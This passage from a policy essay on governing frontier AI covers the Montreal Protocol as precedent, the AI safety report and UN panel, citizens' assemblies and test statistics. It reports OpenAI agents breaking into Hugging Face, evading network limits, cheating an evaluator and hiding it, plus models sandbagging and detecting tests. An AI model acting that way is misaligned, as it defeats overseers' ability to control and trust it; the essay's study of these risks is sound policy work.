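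The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, ties scientific advice much more closely to rules. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would break down high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British researchers reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole.

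The first version of the Montreal Protocol was weak. It required industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to freeze their use of halons, which are chemicals used in fire extinguishers. But the treaty requires its parties to reassess the controls at least every four years, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each reassessment.

Three panels now advise the countries that are parties to the Montreal Protocol. One assesses the state of the ozone layer, and another assesses how ozone loss affects health and the environment. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, works out which uses of a chemical have a substitute, and at what cost. For example, it reviewed countries' requests to keep using CFCs in asthma inhalers. Many of the experts on its specialist committees work for companies that make or use the chemicals, but the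 parties make the decision.

After hearing from the panels, the parties can tighten the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers through a procedure called adjustment. A party must circulate its proposal six months before the meeting. If every effort at consensus fails, the proposal can pass with a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. Six months after the official notice, the new limit binds every party, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

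The parties used adjustment almost at once. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out of the original CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. The parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, though the possibility of a vote presumably discourages holding out.

Trade measures gave countries a reason to join. From 1990, parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later exports to those countries. The bans also came to cover products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out therefore lost customers and suppliers, unless it could show that it was obeying the limits anyway. A fund set up in 1990 pays developing countries' extra costs. Every UN member state has joined.

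The parties to the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. In its 2022 assessment, the scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica, if countries keep to current policies. Measurements have also exposed cheating. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery.

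Some of this success depended on the chemistry of CFCs. Anyone with the right instruments can measure them in the air, whereas no monitoring station can detect what an AI model can do. CFCs also had substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Like CFCs, frontier AI has few producers, but they have no harmless substitute to sell in place of a dangerous model.

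The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure depends less on the chemistry. Governments could list the dangers they want to control in an AI agreement, and let a double majority revise the capability thresholds after each expert report. The reports would have to come much more often than every four years. Some governments would also refuse to let other countries' votes bind them, although the Montreal Protocol lets a party leave with a year's notice once its obligations have applied for four years.

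### The International AI Safety Report

AI has two scientific panels, but neither has a body like the parties to the Montreal Protocol to act on its findings. Yoshua Bengio chairs the older panel, which produces the International AI Safety Report. Britain, 28 other countries and the EU launched the report at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

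Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the current International AI Safety Report with a team of more than 30, mostly from universities and research organisations. Experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations reviewed a draft, but they gave "technical feedback only", and the writers had full discretion over the text. The listed countries include China but not the United States. Governments have much less control over this report than over an IPCC summary, and no government has to accept any of it.

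Britain is the one government with a special role. Staff from its AI Security Institute run the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Montreal that Bengio founded. Pouget and colleagues point out that Britain set the original procedures alone and gave the chair full editorial control. The Irish representative used the right to dissent from the interim version, objecting that its tone was "excessively negative".

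Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but some of their findings bear directly on the weapons test. They report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because the companies' own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A committee setting a pass mark therefore needs to know that a low score on the weapons test is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

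An annual report soon proved too slow to keep up with AI. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl cite a study of the software and research tasks that the best systems could complete half the time. Between January and August 2025, the length of those tasks grew from about 40 minutes of human work to more than two hours. The report's team therefore began publishing shorter "key updates". The second, on technical safeguards and risk management, appeared on 25 November 2025, according to *Second key update* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. The two updates and two full reports all came out within about 13 months.

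### The UN's panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly (2025) set up its own scientific panel without a vote. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend 40 experts, balanced by region and gender. No more than two could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees were ineligible. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

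By the time the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the United States opposed the panel, calling it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate". It forced a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay voting alongside it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Two of the 40 members are nevertheless American, and two are Chinese. Ukraine abstained because it believed that an expert Russia had nominated helped manage a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour but urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

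The panel must produce annual reports that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it, and it can add briefs on particular subjects. Its mandate excludes military AI. The members take this to exclude military misuse of biology and chemistry, so they could assess whether a model helps a terrorist with a pathogen but not whether it helps an army.

The panel first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report covers seven areas, including agriculture, child safety and the reliability of AI agents. On biological weapons, the panel found that AI is gradually lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that the size of the risk "remain[s] poorly understood". That finding gives a committee little help in setting a pass mark. The panel came close to prescribing policy when it called a UN-based platform "one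 promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The brief examines the break-in as a case of misalignment, in which AI agents pursued goals that conflicted with what people intended. Between May and July, without a human directing the individual steps, the agents got round network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator, and tried to hide the cheating.

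Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is and made no recommendations. It reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle similar problems and left the choice to governments.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to both the panel's choice of case and its framing. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of the company giving them a fixed goal, blocking the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforcing few rules. In their view, a panel that describes this as a puzzle about the model's goals draws attention away from the company. They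 argue that legal liability for careless companies would be enough reason to act, without relying on a contested theory of catastrophe. They also warn against treating the text agents produce as a record of real intentions.

A government that blames training will fund different remedies from one that blames the company, but the two explanations are compatible. Poor security can explain how the agents were able to get out, and training can explain why they tried. The panel did consider security. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release about the panel's brief, the immediate lesson concerned neglect of basic cybersecurity. The panel also discussed liability, but thought it would be hard to prove what caused a harm or to define reasonable care, and that some losses would be too large for any one company to pay.

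### Independence and company data

Members of the UN panel have promised not to take instructions from any government, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. UN staff help with drafting but answer to the panel on substance. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder, have supported the work. These arrangements give the panel stronger formal protection than a report can have when its secretariat is partly based in one government's testing institute. But the members' terms end in February 2029, and governments unhappy with the findings could press for different members next time.

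The two panels are not very independent of each other. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report. The UN panel also cites that report for its central warning, that governments may have to act before the evidence is complete. So when the two panels agree, governments should treat this as less than two independent confirmations.

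Neither panel can make a company hand over data. Pouget and colleagues noted that the interim safety report relied on published sources and had no way to take in confidential ones. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers of the 2026 edition. Company reviewers can correct mistakes, but they still choose what to reveal. The UN panel could write its brief because OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed the incident and METR had investigated it. If a developer kept a similar incident secret, the panel might never learn of it.

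The Montreal Protocol requires each government to report every year how much of each chemical its companies make, import and export. Governments could similarly collect AI incident reports and their safety institutes' test results, and pass them to a panel under confidentiality rules. This would be useful because, as the UN panel's brief observes, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

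### Can one panel be inclusive, quick and rigorous?

In 2024, before the UN panel existed, Pouget and colleagues argued that a single panel could not win every country's support and also produce fast, focused assessments. Their paper grew out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School's AI governance programme. A panel that wants every country's support has to cover the subjects each one cares about, including the benefits of AI, and this makes it slower and less focused. Involving officials in the drafting makes governments more likely to accept the findings, but it also encourages officials to bargain over them. A panel that relies only on peer-reviewed research will miss the newest evidence, much of which companies hold or researchers publish without review.

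They therefore recommended that the UN run a broad assessment over several years, which scientists and governments would write together on the IPCC model, and that independent scientists write a separate annual report on the risks of advanced AI. The OECD or the network of safety institutes, for example, could host the annual report permanently. They warned that a UN panel made up only of scientists might dilute the material on risk and still fail to win governments' support.

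The UN set up a panel of scientists alone anyway, and the result has been better than feared in one respect. The preliminary report does cover many subjects in little depth, but within three months of it the panel had also published a detailed brief on a single danger. One institution can apparently do both broad and focused work, although one brief is a short record, and the companies and METR had already documented that incident unusually well. Working quickly also meant publishing less finished documents. The first report was explicitly preliminary, and the panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version".

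The warning about political support looks sounder. Two days after the brief appeared, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. His government had not approved any of the panel's findings, so it had no endorsement to withdraw. But line-by-line approval seems unlikely to have produced a usable text by September, or at all. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in July that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

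The safety report has moved towards the role Pouget and colleagues had in mind for it. The 2026 edition drops subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI, partly to complement the UN panel. The report still depends on Britain for much of its secretariat.

Governments discuss the UN panel's work at the Global Dialogue, but none has to respond to it. They could leave the wording of the panel's reports to the scientists and still agree to vote, within a fixed time after each report, on whether to change the capability thresholds. The votes would be recorded, so a government that wanted to ignore the evidence would have to do so publicly.

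## How the public takes part in setting the rules

Citizens can learn from a recorded vote what their government decided about a threshold, but only after the decision. They can take part earlier through elections, written consultations, opinion surveys and citizens' assemblies made up of ordinary people chosen by lot. Voters can replace the officials in charge in an election, and people can send those officials arguments and objections in a consultation. Officials can learn what people already think from a survey, and what people think after hearing evidence and discussing it from an assembly.

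### Elections and written consultations

A voter has one vote to cover taxes, schools, wars and AI, and AI is seldom the top priority. In October, 21% of Americans polled picked AI as one of the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That was three times the share in December 2025, but 61% picked inflation.

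Voters also need parties that offer them a choice they believe in. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% of the 2,140 American adults interviewed by the polling centre AP-NORC in September trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. Those who preferred one party split almost evenly between the two. Legislators also could not learn from any election result whether voters would accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of a biological attack.

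In a written consultation, an agency publishes a draft or a list of questions, anyone can reply in detail before a deadline, and officials are supposed to read the replies before they decide. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared consultations on AI in Australia, which received 510 submissions, the United States, which received 326, and Colombia, which received 73. Academics sent more than half of the Colombian replies, and only one came from someone classed as a private individual. Individuals sent about three-quarters of the American comments, but that consultation was about whether developers should let anyone download their models, a subject that attracted many enthusiasts for open software. Aaronson and Moreno did not find officials responsive to the comments in any of the three countries.

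A consultation can find mistakes even if few people reply. One virologist who spots a flaw in the biological weapons test is more useful than a thousand people who approve of it. But a consultation is a poor way to learn how much risk the public will accept, because the people who reply already care about the subject or have an employer who does.

### What people tell pollsters

Pollsters avoid this problem by choosing whom to ask. In surveys, large majorities of Americans favor safety rules for AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. A year earlier, Gallup had asked people to choose between keeping rules and developing AI faster. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that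 80% wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules.

Support also holds when the trade-off is more specific. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Of 1,690 American adults Verasight surveyed in June, 80% would let the federal government block an AI system found to pose a risk, a power that OpenAI's blueprint would deny to CAISI. Both questions still involved fairly little personal sacrifice for respondents. Fewer people might favour delay if the question mentioned a cancer drug that would arrive two years later.

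Majorities in most other countries want rules too. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 70% thought AI regulation was necessary. The share ranged from 86% in Finland to 48% in India.

People agree much less about who should write the rules, and their answers depend heavily on how pollsters ask. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an American poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, made voters choose between two options. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), another American survey, asked respondents to pick one of seven.

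| Survey | Who answered | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Americans | Pick the three they most trust to regulate AI | Independent experts 48%, new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, international organisation 21%, none 17% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | US adults | Say who should create rules for AI companies, with more than one answer possible | US government 54%, companies together 53%, each company for itself 16% |
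| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Choose between two kinds of safety standard | Government-led 62%, company-led 24% |
| Sargent and colleagues, spring 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Pick the one they would trust most to "manage and operate" highly capable AI | "None of the above" came first; multinational and public-private partnerships led the other answers |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | About 48,000 people in 47 countries | Agree or disagree with each regulator separately | International law 76%, government and industry together 71%, government 69%, industry 65%, independent AI regulator 64% |

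Support for an international regulator was 76% in one survey and 21% in another. The surveys covered different countries and also asked for different kinds of answers. In the 47-country study, which produced the 76%, respondents could agree with every option. People often do so when they can, and most respondents even agreed that industry should regulate AI. The 76% means that few people object to international law on AI, while the 21% means that few Americans would put an international organisation, "such as one run by the United Nations", among their first three choices. Quoting the higher figure as a mandate for a UN agency overstates what the survey found.

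Support for a national agency also depends on how the question is asked. A third of respondents in the Navigator survey put one on their lists, but MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard and Harris poll published the same month wanted a "bipartisan government agency" to regulate AI. Respondents in the Harvard and Harris poll did not have to give up another choice, and the word "bipartisan" makes an agency sound better. Rules written by companies get far more support when the companies would write them together than when each would write its own. That result should encourage the firms planning a joint standards body, although 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

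Americans also distinguish between making rules for AI and testing it. In the Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted the companies to. Most proposals divide the work this way, but the public seems unsure who should decide how much risk to accept.

Even one word in a survey question may affect how people answer. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* found that 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI "effectively". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the share who trust their government to regulate it "responsibly" at 31%. The figures come from different surveys, so the wording may explain only part of the gap.

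The most useful question for an international body is whose leadership people would trust. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in early 2025, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI, with 89% in India and 22% in Greece (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, 2025). The median was 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. In 2026 Pew asked about these three powers in seven middle-income countries, including Bangladesh, Malaysia and Pakistan. This time China ranked first with 43%, followed by the United States with 35% and the EU with 34% (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). Because the surveys covered different sets of countries, they do not show that opinion changed. But the results suggest that the US-led bodies Hassabis and Altman proposed would struggle to win trust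 in much of the world, and that a body led by any one power would face a similar difficulty somewhere.

### How a citizens' assembly works

Citizens' assemblies give a small group the time and information to form better opinions than those recorded in surveys, which people may have formed in seconds. Climate Assembly UK, which six House of Commons committees commissioned in 2019, followed the usual steps.

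The organisers posted invitations to 30,000 randomly chosen households, and about 1,750 people volunteered. A computer then picked 110 of them who together matched the population by age, sex, ethnicity, education, region and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. It also matched them by how worried they were about climate change, so that the assembly would not fill up with activists. Paying members and covering their travel helps people who could not otherwise afford to come.

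Members then met over six weekends in early 2020, moving online when the pandemic began. Researchers explained the basic facts, advocates who disagreed about what to do presented their views, and an outside panel checked the material for balance. Members questioned the speakers and talked in small groups, where a facilitator tried to stop anyone from dominating. Finally, they voted by secret ballot, and the organisers published the recommendations with the level of support for each.

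An assembly on frontier AI could follow the same steps. Members might consider what yearly risk of a serious attack the country should accept in return for the benefits of more capable models. They would hear from virologists, developers, intelligence officials and people with diseases that AI might help to cure. They could then say how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to block a safe one, which is the judgment that experts cannot make for a government. They wouldn't design the biological weapons test.

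What becomes of a citizens' assembly's recommendations depends on politicians. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country replace its constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament put the question to a referendum, and 66% voted to remove the ban in May 2018. France convened 150 citizens on climate policy in 2019, and President Macron promised to pass their proposals on "without filter". He then dropped or weakened many of them, and at their final session the members rated the government's handling of their work 3.3 out of 10.

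### The Cambridge review board

The closest precedent for lay people judging a new and frightening technology came before modern citizens' assemblies. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for experiments that moved genes between species. Some scientists feared an altered microbe might escape and cause disease, while others thought the danger was trivial. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings, and in July the elected city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments and later extended the halt.

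The city manager then appointed a review board of eight residents, none of whom did the research in question. The board included a nurse, a nun who worked in a hospital, a structural engineer, a doctor and the owner of a heating-oil business. Over about four months, the members spent more than 100 hours on the subject. They questioned scientists from both sides and staged a mock trial in which the two camps cross-examined each other.

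In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under stricter conditions than the federal government required. In February the council turned the advice into law, passing the first American ordinance on this kind of research. The ordinance extended the federal guidelines, which had covered only scientists with federal money, to everyone in the city. It added local safety requirements, set up a permanent biohazards committee and banned experiments in the highest risk class.

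The lay board reached a moderate answer that most scientists could accept, although many had expected it to panic or get lost in the details. The rules did not drive the industry away. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, moved to Cambridge a few years later, and the city became a centre of the industry, though probably more because of Harvard and MIT than because of the ordinance.

The board had advantages that an AI panel would lack. Expert guidelines already existed, so its members could adjust a standard instead of writing one. The council could halt the research while the board worked, and the laboratories were inside the city limits. A city official chose the members, a power that a less scrupulous official could have abused. Still, the whole sequence worked, from elected officials to lay judgment to binding law, in about seven months.

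### Deliberation about AI so far

Several governments and companies have tried similar methods on AI, with mixed effects on actual rules.

Taiwan offers the clearest link between a citizens' assembly and a law. In 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. It chose about 450 of the volunteers to form a group that resembled the population, and they discussed remedies online in small groups. They favoured making platforms verify advertisers and share liability for victims' losses. A law passed that July contained versions of both measures. The government was already under pressure to act on fraud, so the assembly probably did more to shape the law and make it easier to defend politically than to cause it.

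In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. Meta published the results but did not commit to acting on them. OpenAI used public input more directly in 2025. It asked about 1,000 people in various countries to judge model responses, compared their views with its written guidelines for its models, and changed some passages where the two disagreed, though OpenAI decided which disagreements mattered.

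Anthropic ran the best-documented experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. In the experiment, members of the public supplied the principles instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

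The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on one another's statements. After voting on at least 30 statements, they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and ideas they considered irrelevant, leaving 275 statements.

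To choose among the remaining statements, they sorted participants into two groups that tended to vote alike, then multiplied the shares of the two groups that agreed with a statement to get its score. This protects the smaller group. If one group is twice the size of the other, a statement with 95% support in the large group and 40% in the small one has about 77% support overall but scores only 0.38 (0.95 × 0.40). A statement with 75% support in both groups has slightly less support overall but scores 0.56. The cut-off in the experiment was about 0.72, so a statement needed roughly 85% agreement in each group, or more in one to make up for less in the other.

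Anthropic then trained two models, one on the public's principles and one on its own. The two did equally well on language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively when the other model refused to answer.

The exercise changed an experimental model and had a small effect on a product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respecting people with disabilities, to the model's constitution. It has since replaced that constitution with a much longer document of its own. Models trained this way also may not follow each specific principle, and *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that researchers had yet to investigate how closely they do.

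*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the method is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection, but only for minorities large enough to show up as a separate group. A bigger limitation for safety standards is that the method keeps only what nearly everyone already accepts. It would readily produce "AI should not help people make weapons" but throw out every proposed risk limit on which people disagree, and those are the limits governments need help with. Participants also heard no experts and held no discussions, so the exercise was closer to an unusually good survey than to an assembly.

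### Objections and the evidence on them

The most common objection to public participation is that most people know too little about AI. In the 47-country study, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), 83% of respondents were not aware of any law or policy on AI in their own country, and about half said they did not understand AI or when others were using it. A Brookings review of 218 opinion studies found that many people hold mixed or inconsistent views. Anthropic's researchers screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI after their pilots produced poor data.

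The public's lack of technical knowledge is a strong argument against setting a safety threshold by opinion poll, but a weaker one against citizens' assemblies, which are designed to inform their members. Between 1996 and 1998, electricity companies in Texas gave randomly chosen customers briefing material and a weekend of discussion with experts. Across eight such events, the share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, and the companies invested heavily in wind power. The citizen board that reviewed genetic engineering research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the 1970s learned enough molecular biology to set sensible conditions for the work.

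A sceptic could instead read the Texas figures as evidence that organisers can steer people. Whoever runs an assembly picks the question, the speakers and the facilitators. Even in Anthropic's experiment, staff wrote 21 sample statements and removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a model could not do it, although the statement shows what some people wanted. Wording and moderation would matter far more if a company were paying for an assembly on whether to release its own product.

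The usual safeguards against organisers steering an assembly are to have opponents approve the briefing material, let members call their own witnesses and publish everything. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) suggests using AI tools to let people outside an assembly help set its agenda, which would take some control from the organisers but give some to whoever runs the tools. Ireland offers a rough test of the usual safeguards. In its assembly, 64% voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, at least in early pregnancy, and 66% of voters in the later referendum chose to remove the ban. The two questions were different, but the referendum gave no sign that organisers had led the assembly to a position the public would reject. Self-selection is harder to fix, because when only about 6% of invitations produce a volunteer, matching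 by age and education cannot guarantee that the volunteers think like everyone else.

Representation across borders is a more serious difficulty, because an assembly of Britons has no claim to speak for Kenyans. In 2021 a group of organisations convened a 100-member Global Assembly on the climate. The organisers drew 100 points on the map at random, weighted by population, and local groups recruited people near each one. The members deliberated online for 68 hours, with interpreters, and presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The assembly showed that a worldwide lottery is possible, but its sample was too small to reveal much about any one country, and negotiators had no duty to read the declaration.

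Running the same assembly in 20 or 30 countries would probably be better. If most of them accepted similar levels of risk from biological misuse, governments would have good reason to set a common threshold. If they differed widely, the results would support common tests with limits set by each country. Either result would help negotiators more than another survey showing that people want AI to be safe.

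The remaining objection is that governments will ignore the results, as France and the three consultations show they often do. The solution has to come from the rules of the body that receives the advice. Better deliberation cannot solve the problem, since the French convention was among the most thorough ever held.

### Giving public input some force

Practitioners often describe public participation as a scale from informing people, to consulting them, to working with them, to letting them decide. Most public input on AI so far has been consultation. An international standards body could go further by giving the public a right to have their input answered, seats on the body, or a veto over its standards.

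A duty to respond to citizens' recommendations is the easiest option to adopt. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community has had one since 2019. A permanent council of citizens picks subjects, assemblies chosen by lot make recommendations, and the parliament must debate them and give reasons for any it rejects. An AI standards body could have to publish a reasoned reply, within perhaps 90 days, before it adopted or relaxed a capability threshold. Governments would give up no power, but they would have to explain publicly any decision to accept more risk than informed citizens wanted. To prevent vague replies, the rule should require the body to state the level of risk it chose and why.

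Seats on the standards body would let members of the public help settle the details. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority already has lay members, and civil society groups attend standards committees, mostly without a vote. Two or three lay members among dozens of government delegates would be easy to outvote, and they might come to share the outlook of the experts around them. They could still ask why a test measures one thing and not another, and tell outsiders when the answer was poor. They would need pay, their own staff and short terms.

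A veto would make governments listen, but it is the hardest power to justify. Voters cannot remove 100 people chosen by lot, just as they cannot remove experts, and an assembly that takes months to convene could block an urgent safety measure. A narrower power avoids the worst of these problems. Tighter rules would take effect immediately, but the assembly could send any decision to accept more risk back to governments once, and they could then confirm it by a recorded vote.

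Even this would be ambitious for a UN body in which many member governments are not accountable to voters. A group of willing democracies could start with the duty to respond, run their assemblies on the same question and publish the answers side by side. A government outside the group could ignore the exercise, but its citizens could still read what people elsewhere had decided.

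## How compliance is tested and verified

Someone has to find out whether developers stay within the level of risk a government accepts. In the 2026 proposals, "verification" can mean testing a model, auditing the company that built it, or checking that a state keeps its promises to other states.

| Subject | Who does the checking | Access they need | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | The developer, a safety institute or private testers such as METR | The model, ideally including a version without its safeguards | Scores with a margin of error |
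| A company | Certification bodies and other outside auditors | Records, staff and internal systems | A certificate or a list of failings |
| A state | Other states or an international agency | Sites, records and equipment on the state's territory | A finding that the state kept its commitments, broke them, or did not give enough access to tell |

A company with perfect records may still release a model that helps someone make a pathogen, and a developer whose model passes every test may be training a more dangerous one in another country. An international system would therefore need to audit companies' records, test their models and monitor training across countries.

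### What a clean test result proves

In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister call for independent tests against agreed thresholds before developers release new systems. To set these thresholds, governments need to know how much a test can prove.

Suppose testers ask a model for help with a pathogen in 300 different ways, and it refuses every time. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. Let *p* be the chance that the model fails on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

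(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the failure rate were higher, the testers would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

The 300 refusals therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. If they allow for one failure, they need about 47,000.

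A failure rate of 1% gives weak protection against someone who keeps trying. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that chance falls to about 1%.

Officials would want to limit the yearly risk of an attack, which neither figure measures. To calculate that risk, someone must also estimate how many people would try, how often, and whether the model's answer would be enough for them to succeed, and testing helps with only part of this.

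### Why real tests prove less

Real attempts are rarely independent. Most laboratories couldn't write 30,000 different requests, so they repeat or slightly reword a smaller number. If testers make 30 requests ten times each and the model always treats the same request in the same way, the 300 attempts provide only as much information as 30, and the bound rises from 1% to 10%. If the correlation between repeats is 0.5, a standard correction gives about 55 effective attempts and a bound of about 5.5%. Attackers also search for a request that works rather than choosing requests at random.

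Elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities, matters just as much. A model may fail a task because it can't do it, because the instructions were poor, or because it is holding back. In a 2025 exercise by Britain's AI Security Institute, one team trained some models to underperform in certain conditions, and another team could not reliably tell them from the others. Further training consistently brought out the hidden abilities. If these results hold more widely, an evaluator who can only send questions to a model has too little access to rule out a dangerous ability.

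Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better than they would in real use, as the International AI Safety Report warned. More attempts don't solve this problem, because 30,000 refusals from a model that has detected a test are weak evidence of how it behaves when it hasn't detected one.

### When several laboratories test the same model

Governments can work on these problems through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. Britain coordinates the network in 2026, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by UK AISI, the British institute.

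For the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that Singapore's first score on primary-school mathematics problems was 89.9%, while the American score was 96.4%. The institutes shared their code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted answers and how much the model could write before it was cut off. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

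On a reading test, the institutes' scores for the same model differed because of deliberate choices. The American institute told the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining its instructions. The model scored 82.7 there, compared with 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain, so it would have crossed a capability threshold of 80 only in the American test. These were easy public tests of a model that anyone could download. Institutes that can't show one another their weapons questions would find it harder to work out why their results differed.

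Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise, on testing in different languages, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris that February. The third exercise covered AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, and the United States is not among them. One part used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to test whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. One model's results were safe about 57% of the time in its best language, and the other's about 35%. In an earlier exercise, which tested ordinary conversations, the highest figure for any language was about 99%, though the models and tasks were different.

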